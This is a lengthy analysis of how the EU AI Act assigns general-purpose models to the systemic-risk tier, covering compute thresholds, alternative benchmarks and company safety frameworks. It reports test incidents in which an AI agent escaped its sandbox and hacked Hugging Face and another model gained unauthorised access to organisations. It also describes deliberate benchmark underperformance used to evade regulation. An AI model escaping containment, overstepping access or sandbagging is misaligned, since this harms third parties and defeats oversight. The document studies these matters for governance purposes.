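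Suppose the Commission designates Model Y on 1 February 2027. The provider can ask for reassessment from 1 August. If the Commission confirms the designation on 1 November, the provider can ask again from 1 May 2028. The Act gives the Commission no deadline for its answer and does not suspend the duties while the provider waits. The Commission must take a reasoned request into account, but it has some discretion because it "may" decide to reassess.

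The reasons have to relate to Annex XIII, and several of its criteria can't shift in the provider's favor, since Model Y's parameter count, training data and training compute won't shrink. Its position relative to other models and its number of users could still change. If the leading models are far ahead of Model Y by August and many of its business customers have moved to them, the provider has a good argument. New safeguards would probably not help, since the annex doesn't mention them.

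The rule is less clear when new evidence concerns facts that predate the designation. For example, researchers might show in May 2027 that Model Y's excellent benchmark scores came from test questions in its training data. The contamination happened before the designation, but nobody could have cited the finding then. A strict reading would exclude the finding. The better reading is probably that the reason arose when the finding did, because otherwise a model could stay in the tier on evidence known to be wrong.

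Reassessment is open only to models designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model was trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and singled out by the Commission as dangerous can therefore request reassessment after six months, while a provider that failed to rebut the presumption for a mediocre model at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP cannot. It is hard to see a policy reason for this difference.

### Practice since August 2026

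The Commission's first formal step was to send the information requests of 24 August. Mätzler notes that their title, "Simple request for information", was misleading, because answering them was not simple. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described their content two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain:

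- how they protect the models and the physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients of the security questions. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

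These questions concerned how companies carry out their duties, not which tier their models belong to. But since the AI Office put additional questions to providers of systemic-risk models, it must have had some idea who those providers were, from notifications or its own research. It has also opened channels that could reveal models nobody has notified. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. The Commission's best source on a model just below the threshold may be an employee who knows the true size of the training run.

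Two incidents in the summer of 2026 then drew much of the attention. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

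According to Euronews, cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (questions summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, but the Commission's page on the panel mentions no qualified alert. There may still have been one, since the rules on what the panel must publish don't expressly include alerts.

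Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Such proceedings could produce the first official ruling on when a model enters the tier. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. If a model in a company's test environment is not yet a general-purpose AI model, the Commission cannot designate it, and its provider has no systemic-risk duties for it. Yet the rules on early notification and on assessing risks during training would achieve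 little if the duties began only at launch. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may argue that the duties apply before launch.

An open letter to EU leaders in November, whose signatories include The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The access rules in Regulation 2026/1755 already allow much of this checking, but the Commission has not publicly used them yet, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

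As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any designation decisions, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires it to publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secrets and intellectual property. The Act sets no date for the first version of the list. Confidentiality may partly explain the delay, because providers notify the Commission before training and a complete list would reveal unannounced models. But the Commission could still list models that are already on sale. Until it does, a company that wants to know the tier of a model it builds on has to ask the provider.

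## How the EU threshold can be changed and what could replace it

EU lawmakers settled on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in late 2023, when only a handful of models exceeded it. The largest known training run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, according to the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP is almost two and a half years behind Grok 4 in scale, but the law still presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

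### What a delegated act can change

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. These acts can amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no schedule for reviews. Article 52(4) also allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

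The Commission could use these powers to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, or to define which benchmarks indicate high-impact capabilities. It probably could not drop compute altogether, because Article 51(2) makes compute the basis of the presumption and a delegated act may not change the essential elements of an EU law. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the list of regulated models, which would also require amending the Act.

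Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Each has three months to object and can extend this period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. This process is much faster than passing a new law. Still, if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would be about 50 percent bigger after three months and more than twice as big after six.

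No draft of such an act appears to be public as of early December 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. With enforcement about to start, this conflict may help to explain the Commission's caution. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, does not appear to have changed Article 51 or 52.

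### How many models exceed the threshold

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote it for 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It lists another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The list doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. It stops in mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the threshold still fitted the chairs' plans then.

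Even this count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Several of the models have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could mean they are actually below the threshold.

Forecasts differ far more. In the Joint Research Centre's study of compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues forecast 25 to 2,007 models for the year from August 2025, a range too wide for a regulator to plan with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even the low end of that estimate is far more than a code written for 5 to 15 providers seems to expect, although one provider can have many models.

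Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the AI Office can concentrate on a manageable number of models. Of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have remained. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have dropped out. For eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside the companies could have known whether they exceeded the new threshold.

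Raising the threshold tenfold would also bring only short relief, offsetting about 17 months of growth if training compute increases fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^26 in 2027 would therefore cover roughly as many models as 10^25 did in mid-2025.

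The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues object that companies could not be sure of the threshold when planning a model, and that the leading developers could move it by choosing what to disclose. Their most serious concern is that it may miss models that use better algorithms to reach similar capabilities with less compute. They lean towards continuous monitoring by an expert body and also suggest formal reviews twice a year and published projections to help companies plan.

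The procedure for delegated acts is poorly suited to changing the threshold twice a year, since at least half of each six-month period could pass before the new threshold took effect. The Commission might avoid this delay by adopting a formula once and calculating each new threshold from it, but it is unclear whether Article 51(3) allows that.

### Whether compute still predicts capability

Raising the threshold makes sense if the tier is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day. If the tier is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Epoch AI notes that published estimates of this yearly reduction range from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 5.3. If an ability required 10^25 FLOP in 2023, three years later it would require 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at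 the slowest rate and 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the fastest. The lower figure is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, which favours raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would catch many old models. They would rather have the Commission designate unusually capable small models one by one. They also point out that an ability may become less dangerous as society develops defences against it. That may be true of some cyberattacks if defenders have the same tools, but it seems less likely for help with biological weapons, where defences take years to build.

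Distilling a model from a larger one widens the gap between compute and ability, because the count excludes the larger model's training. Letting a model work longer on each question also widens it, because the count excludes the compute used to answer. Developers have also been putting more compute into the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on these stages, and they admit that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

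The threshold would work worst if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved their existing ones through later training that uses little compute. Compute would then be almost useless for identifying the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, and the growth in the largest training runs suggests that companies still consider scale worth paying for.

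The main argument for keeping compute is that providers know the figure before training starts. Benchmarks can be run only on a finished model, and users can be counted only once it is on sale. In a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models deserve further scrutiny, partly because outsiders can verify it. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study, so the two papers are not independent support. Outsiders can also verify compute only roughly, because estimates based on a company's chips and estimates based on the model's design can differ by a factor of two.

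Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold spares developers with small budgets. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, based on a 2024 estimate, and say that computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the same training run would cost less than $4 million two years later, which many start-ups could afford.

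Critics object to relying on any single number. The think tank CERRE (2025) considers the compute thresholds a significant departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. The researcher Sara Hooker argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the 10^25 threshold has no clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues largely concede her point about smaller models, but reply that the Commission can designate a capable model of any size. This answer depends on the Commission using that power, and it has not published any designations so far.

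### A benchmark score with a reference model

The Joint Research Centre (2025) published its study of compute alongside five others by outside experts. Four of those five are relevant to what could supplement or replace the threshold. None of them is Commission policy.

The most developed proposal is the weighted benchmark score of Hobbhahn and colleagues. Their trial with 33 models used the tests MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, their method produced this formula:

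Score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × programming − 5.25

The final number only shifts the scale so that an average model in the sample scores about zero. The study uses GPT-4o as its example of a reference model, which sets the threshold at GPT-4o's score of 0.99.

Suppose the hypothetical Model Y answers 75 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, 50 percent in science, 60 percent in mathematics and 85 percent in programming:

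(2.60 × 0.75) + (3.27 × 0.50) + (2.30 × 0.60) + (1.98 × 0.85) − 5.25 ≈ 1.40

Model Y would be in the higher tier. If the regulator updated the reference after six months to OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.79, Model Y would leave the tier even though the model itself had not changed. The study's proposal is designed to work this way so that the threshold follows the most advanced models.

The study's scores can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates of compute for the same models:

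| Model | Score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Higher tier by score? | Higher tier by compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | Probably below 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The two methods disagree about four of these five models, and the model with the best score in the whole study probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. The comparison between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-405B is the most reliable, because both compute figures come from published details. Llama used almost five times as much compute as Qwen but did clearly worse, and a benchmark score could correct the mistake of judging such models by compute. Epoch AI inferred the compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus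 from benchmark results, so they are not independent of the scores. The five models are also not a random sample of the 33.

#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, but this rule reacts late. In their data, the three highest-ranked models scored 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 percent in programming, so the test would have stayed, although they say it may already be saturated. Errors in the answer key lengthen the delay. If 4 percent of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model may never score above 96 percent, and the test would stay in use until the regulator used its discretion to lower the ceiling.

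Saturation also compresses the score, which the formula caps at 4.90. A model with 95 percent on every test would get 4.39 and one with 98 percent would get 4.70, but the two might differ greatly in how well they carry out, for example, a week-long research project. Tests of this kind are largely too easy for the leading models of late 2026. The study proposes adding harder tests in which models act as software or machine-learning engineers, and reviewing the whole set every six months. However, every replacement would change the weights, and the regulator would have to retest older models to keep their scores comparable.

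#### Deliberate underperformance

Model Y's provider could get below the original threshold of 0.99 by making the model worse at the science test, which has the largest weight. A drop from 50 to 37 percent on that test would reduce the model's overall score from 1.40 to 0.97.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a shortcut that would make the tier easier to avoid. To save costs, a model scoring below 65 percent on the knowledge test would not have to take the others. With this cut-off, which is only illustrative, Model Y could avoid the tier by dropping from 75 to 64 percent on that test alone. The full formula would still give 1.11 and keep it in the tier, but nobody would calculate it. The shortcut would be safer if the regulator occasionally ran all the tests on models that had stopped at the first.

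The study's defences are reasonable for the question-and-answer tests. It prescribes how to run them, forbids training on the test questions, and lets the regulator replace the provider's result with its own if it gets a substantially better score using the same methods. It also predicts that companies will avoid low scores because customers would see them. That incentive is weaker for a model that a company uses internally or sells under a private contract. Tests in which a model uses tools are harder to police, because the results depend on the software around the model, and a company can make that software slightly worse without leaving much evidence.

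An honest mistake can look the same as cheating. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, came fifth. The researchers had no reason to want a low score for R1 and reported the problem themselves, but a regulator who saw only the score would have put one of the best models of early 2025 near the bottom.

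The ranking was otherwise fairly stable. Removing any one of the four tests left the order of about 96 percent of model pairs unchanged. This stability matters less for models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and a science score 1.6 percentage points higher would have put it in the tier.

Such a score would work best as a second step after compute. The provider would notify the Commission before training, as it does now, and the finished model's score would then determine whether it stayed in the tier. Rebuttals already work a little like this, except that each provider chooses its own tests and must submit its case within two weeks.

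### Counting users

Compute and benchmarks do not measure harm that comes from a model's popularity. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view may have little effect on any one person, but even one that is not especially capable could shift public opinion if millions of people use it every day.

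They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes people who only read an article it wrote. Every month, companies that offer access to models would report how many users had sent each model more than a set number of requests, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. Suppose 1.2 million people use a model through its developer's chatbot and 700,000 use it through another company's app, which connects by API. The developer would see the app as a single API customer, but the other company would report its 700,000 users, bringing the total to about 1.9 million.

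Röttger and colleagues expect reach to become relevant at millions of users. That is far above the 10,000 registered business users at which Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market, although one business can have thousands of employees. Röttger and colleagues also expect that hundreds of companies would have to report, but leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. Downloads and online mentions are public, but they don't show how many people in the EU use a particular model in a given month.

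The main difficulty is that the higher tier's duties don't fit this kind of risk very well. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that duties like protecting a model's weights from theft have little to do with bias. A provider could test for political bias as part of its risk assessment, but would also have to pay for security designed for much more dangerous models. Reach makes more sense as one factor among several, which is how the study presents it. If the Commission had time to investigate only one of two models of similar ability, reach could help it choose.

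### Measuring changes in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem: how to tell when a modified model has become a new one. The Commission's guidelines use compute for this too, with a limit of one third of the original model's training compute. The paper proposes looking at what the model does instead.

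A regulator could test both versions and compare their strengths in different areas, or compare their answers question by question. The second method can reveal changes that don't affect the average score. Two versions that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly have the same score, but they could differ on up to 60 questions if each correctly answers the 30 that the other gets wrong. Since testing is slow and expensive, the study also discusses predicting the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as how much compute or data it used. Researchers would first have to run experiments to find out how well these predictions work.

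Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no limit for how much a model must change to count as a new one. They also leave aside when a change should move a model into or out of the higher tier, though they mention fine-tuning that teaches a model about biological or nuclear weapons, or makes it forget what it knows. Even if a provider could prove that its model had permanently lost a dangerous ability, the present rules would still count its original compute, because later training never reduces the total. A behavioural test could detect the loss, but it would have to be demanding, because a model may only appear to have forgotten something, and further training might bring the knowledge back.

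### Safety benchmarks

A highly capable model is not always high-risk, and one somewhat behind the leaders can still be dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger, based on tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, manipulates people, or escapes human control.

Testing would have two stages. All general-purpose models would take relatively cheap tests of ability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored worryingly high or showed a warning sign would go on to more expensive tests for specific dangers, as would models intended for sensitive fields such as medicine. This last condition is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers often don't know who will use them or what for.

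Vanschoren describes the available tests as immature. The best ones are for cybersecurity, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One measure he lists for loss of control is the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete by itself, but this reflects what a model can do, not whether it would resist its operators. Many models fail more than 10 percent of the time on AI Luminate, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, so a strict pass mark could put a large part of the market in the higher tier.

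Using AI Luminate to assign the tier would also conflict with the Commission's position on rebuttals. AI Luminate measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous material, so a model can pass because its developer trained it to refuse. The Commission does not accept such safeguards as a reason to leave the tier. The conflict disappears if a bad result can put a model into the tier but a good result cannot take it out. Safety benchmarks would then help the Commission find dangerous models below the compute threshold, but would not reduce how many models above it are in the tier.

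### How a model leaves the tier

High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models at the time, so a model that had them in 2026 may not have them in 2029. But only models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can be reassessed under Article 52(5). A model classified through the presumption has no equivalent procedure for removing its classification.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in early 2027. The model is among the best available, so the provider files no rebuttal. By 2030 the leading models are far ahead, and the provider keeps the old one available for a few customers who built products on it. If the Commission had designated the model under Annex XIII, the provider could point to these changes and ask for a reassessment. Without a designation, it has no formal procedure for requesting one, although its evidence would be just as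 good.

The guidelines make the rule more lopsided. New facts can put a model back in the tier after a successful rebuttal, but no matching rule lets new facts take a model out if the provider's rebuttal failed or the provider reasonably never filed one.

Lawmakers seem more likely to have overlooked models that enter the tier without a decision than to have meant to make leaving difficult for them. They probably thought of reassessment as a check on the Commission's judgement. An old model keeps its dangerous abilities when better ones appear, and new tools can make it more useful to an attacker. Hacker and colleagues also worry about older models leaving the tier while people still use them. But these concerns apply equally to designated models, which can leave.

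The gap may also treat old and new models differently in a way nobody intended. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If they can wait until then to notify the Commission, they can attach a rebuttal that compares a model from 2024 with the best models of 2027, and the rebuttal should usually succeed. A provider that launched a similar model in late 2025 had to compare it with the models of that time and cannot redo the comparison later.

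If a delegated act raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer presume that Model X, with its 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, has high-impact capabilities. Model X would then presumably leave the tier unless the Commission designated it, although the act would need transitional rules to make this clear. Raising the threshold would not automatically release models designated under Annex XIII, because their place in the tier depends on a Commission decision.

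The Commission could also remove a model from the list of systemic-risk models on its own initiative. Article 52(6) requires it to keep the list up to date, which suggests that it can take models off. A provider can write to the AI Office to ask for removal, but the Act gives it no right to an answer on the merits. Withdrawing an obsolete model from the market may be easier than arguing for its removal from the list, at least if customers can move to a newer one. Withdrawal is less useful to a provider that has published the weights, since other people can keep running their copies.

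The benchmark score of Hobbhahn and colleagues would largely close the gap, since models would leave the tier whenever an update raised the threshold above their score. A simpler remedy would be to extend Article 52(5) to every model in the tier and let the Commission keep some duties, such as incident reporting, for old models that many people still use. This would require amending the Act, because delegated acts can change thresholds, benchmarks and criteria but not the right to reassessment. In the meantime, the Commission could promise in its guidelines to consider new evidence about older models, which the current version does not do.

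## How company safety frameworks assign a model to a tier

AI companies were sorting their own models by danger before the AI Act became law. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Under these frameworks, a model's tier depends on what it can do rather than on how much computation went into it. The company tests whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. It also chooses the tests, interprets the results and picks the safeguards.

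### From a named danger to a safeguard

The frameworks use different terms for much the same procedure. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, condensed it into a template in which developers compare the risk assessment results with a set of tiers, check whether the safeguards are good enough for that level of risk, and then decide whether to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in the most detail, starting with the choice of dangers. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and the company must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021,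 and it must be either immediate or irreparable.

Three areas currently meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear weapons don't, partly because nobody can fully study that danger without classified information. A company may therefore leave even a large danger out of its tiers because it can't test for it properly.

For each area, the company then describes in words what a model must be able to do to cross a threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can carry out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets by itself, or can automatically find and exploit security flaws that matter in practice. Experts could easily disagree about whether a network is reasonably hardened, so the company also needs tests whose scores can stand in for the description.

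OpenAI begins with quick automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. If the results are unclear, the company can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

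Someone then has to decide what the results mean. Suppose a company tests a model on 50 simulated networks, having decided beforehand that breaking into 20 would be a warning sign. The model breaks into 17, but better tools have raised such results by about a quarter in the past, and a similar increase would bring this one to 21. The company hasn't shown that the model has reached the threshold, but it can't rule that out.

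OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that OpenAI has treated some models in this position as if they had crossed the threshold. This is cautious, and it saves the company from having to prove something its tests may be unable to prove. A model that fails a basic test of laboratory knowledge probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because the real task involves much more than the test.

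The tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model passes every test that could have ruled out a danger, the company has to rely on expert judgement. Anthropic had roughly reached this point with one of its thresholds for automated research by February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

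The last step is to apply the safeguards that the tier requires. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. A High model needs enough safeguards before release and protection from theft during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Depending on the danger, the safeguards may have to stop people from misusing the model, stop the model from acting against its operators' wishes, or both.

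### Capability and remaining risk

A capability tier describes what a model could do without safeguards. The remaining risk is the likelihood and severity of harm after the company adds them. A model in the highest capability tier with good safeguards can have a lower remaining risk than a weaker model with none.

For example, in its announcement *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its Critical tier for cybersecurity and also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Readers who saw only the tier might have expected OpenAI to withhold the model, while the release decision alone wouldn't have shown them how much depended on the safeguards.

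The Commission similarly refuses to accept safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal. Under both approaches, safeguards help a provider meet a tier's requirements but don't move the model to a lower tier.

Companies also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already make possible. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with hardly any protection, OpenAI may require weaker safeguards for its own model. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The weaker safeguards do not change the model's capability tier.

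This exception is understandable, since strict safeguards on one model achieve less if an attacker can use another. But it also means the least careful developer can affect what everyone else's tiers require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a check on this. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive can't approve it without the board.

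### Who decides at each company

The table compares the two companies' frameworks. OpenAI's version is much older. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, 15 April 2025 |
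| Tiers | Four separate thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High and Critical, in each of three areas |
| Example of a threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High, in biology and chemistry: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
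| When the company assesses models | For a Risk Report every three to six months, and in between for significantly more capable or riskier models | Before a deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards, and during development if forecasts suggest severe risk |
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
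| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk is important to the case; the policy gives them no express veto otherwise | The board |
| What the company publishes | The Risk Report, with each redaction marked and usually explained | For major deployments, the tests, results and reasons for release, plus the safeguards for models above High; it may redact or summarise |

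In ordinary cases, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the board.

Anthropic's thresholds are looser than tiers in the usual sense. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy matched each level of capability with a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't have those safeguards ready in time. The current policy lists what the company plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, so crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers every measure it considers necessary.

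The threshold for automated research is the most mathematical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers it crossed if AI progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, double its previous rate, probably because of automation, and the trend points to even greater acceleration. Doubling is a bigger change than it may sound. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Double the rate means fitting two such years into one:

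9 × 9 = 81

Progress would therefore have to be 81-fold in a year rather than 18-fold. Anthropic would have to work out how much of this came from AI and how much from extra staff or computers, and it could not do that from a benchmark alone.

At both companies, insiders make important judgements before anyone applies a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can reject its advice or decide without it. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model is unusually risky, so the deadline falls later if staff are slow to reach that conclusion.

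Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same outline. Version 3, from September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. One level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that danger. Before launching a model that has reached one of these levels, Google reviews the case that it is safe and makes the decision internally.

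### What the Code of Practice adds

A company that ignores its own voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation. The risk is greater for companies that sign the Code of Practice and provide systemic-risk models in the EU. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to adopt a safety framework, carry it out and keep it up to date. A signatory that disregards one of its own tiers weakens its evidence that it is meeting its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, and breaching those duties can lead to a fine.

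Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe and justify its tiers in the framework and to outline the safeguards it would need at each one. The company must also say when it will run quick tests during a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training compute or before more users get access. If governments or other outsiders can influence whether it goes ahead with a model, it must explain how.

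The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 50 percent chance by the end of 2027, and must state its assumptions. These forecasts could be very useful to the AI Office, which might otherwise learn about a dangerous capability only when a company finds it. OpenAI's public summary of its framework doesn't appear to include any forecasts, but the AI Office receives the unredacted version.

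A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. If the provider of the hypothetical Model X notifies on 15 March, it would need a confirmed framework by 12 April, almost three weeks before training starts. It would have to decide what counts as dangerous before it has a model to test, which makes it harder to set the thresholds to suit the test results.

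Measure 4.1 deals with the tiers themselves. For each systemic risk that the company identifies, they must:

- describe capabilities, although the company may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk
- be measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin because tests may miss some of what the model can do, the model may later improve, and people may get around safeguards. In the example of the 50 networks, a margin of a quarter would make 17 successes a reason to act. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce them and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

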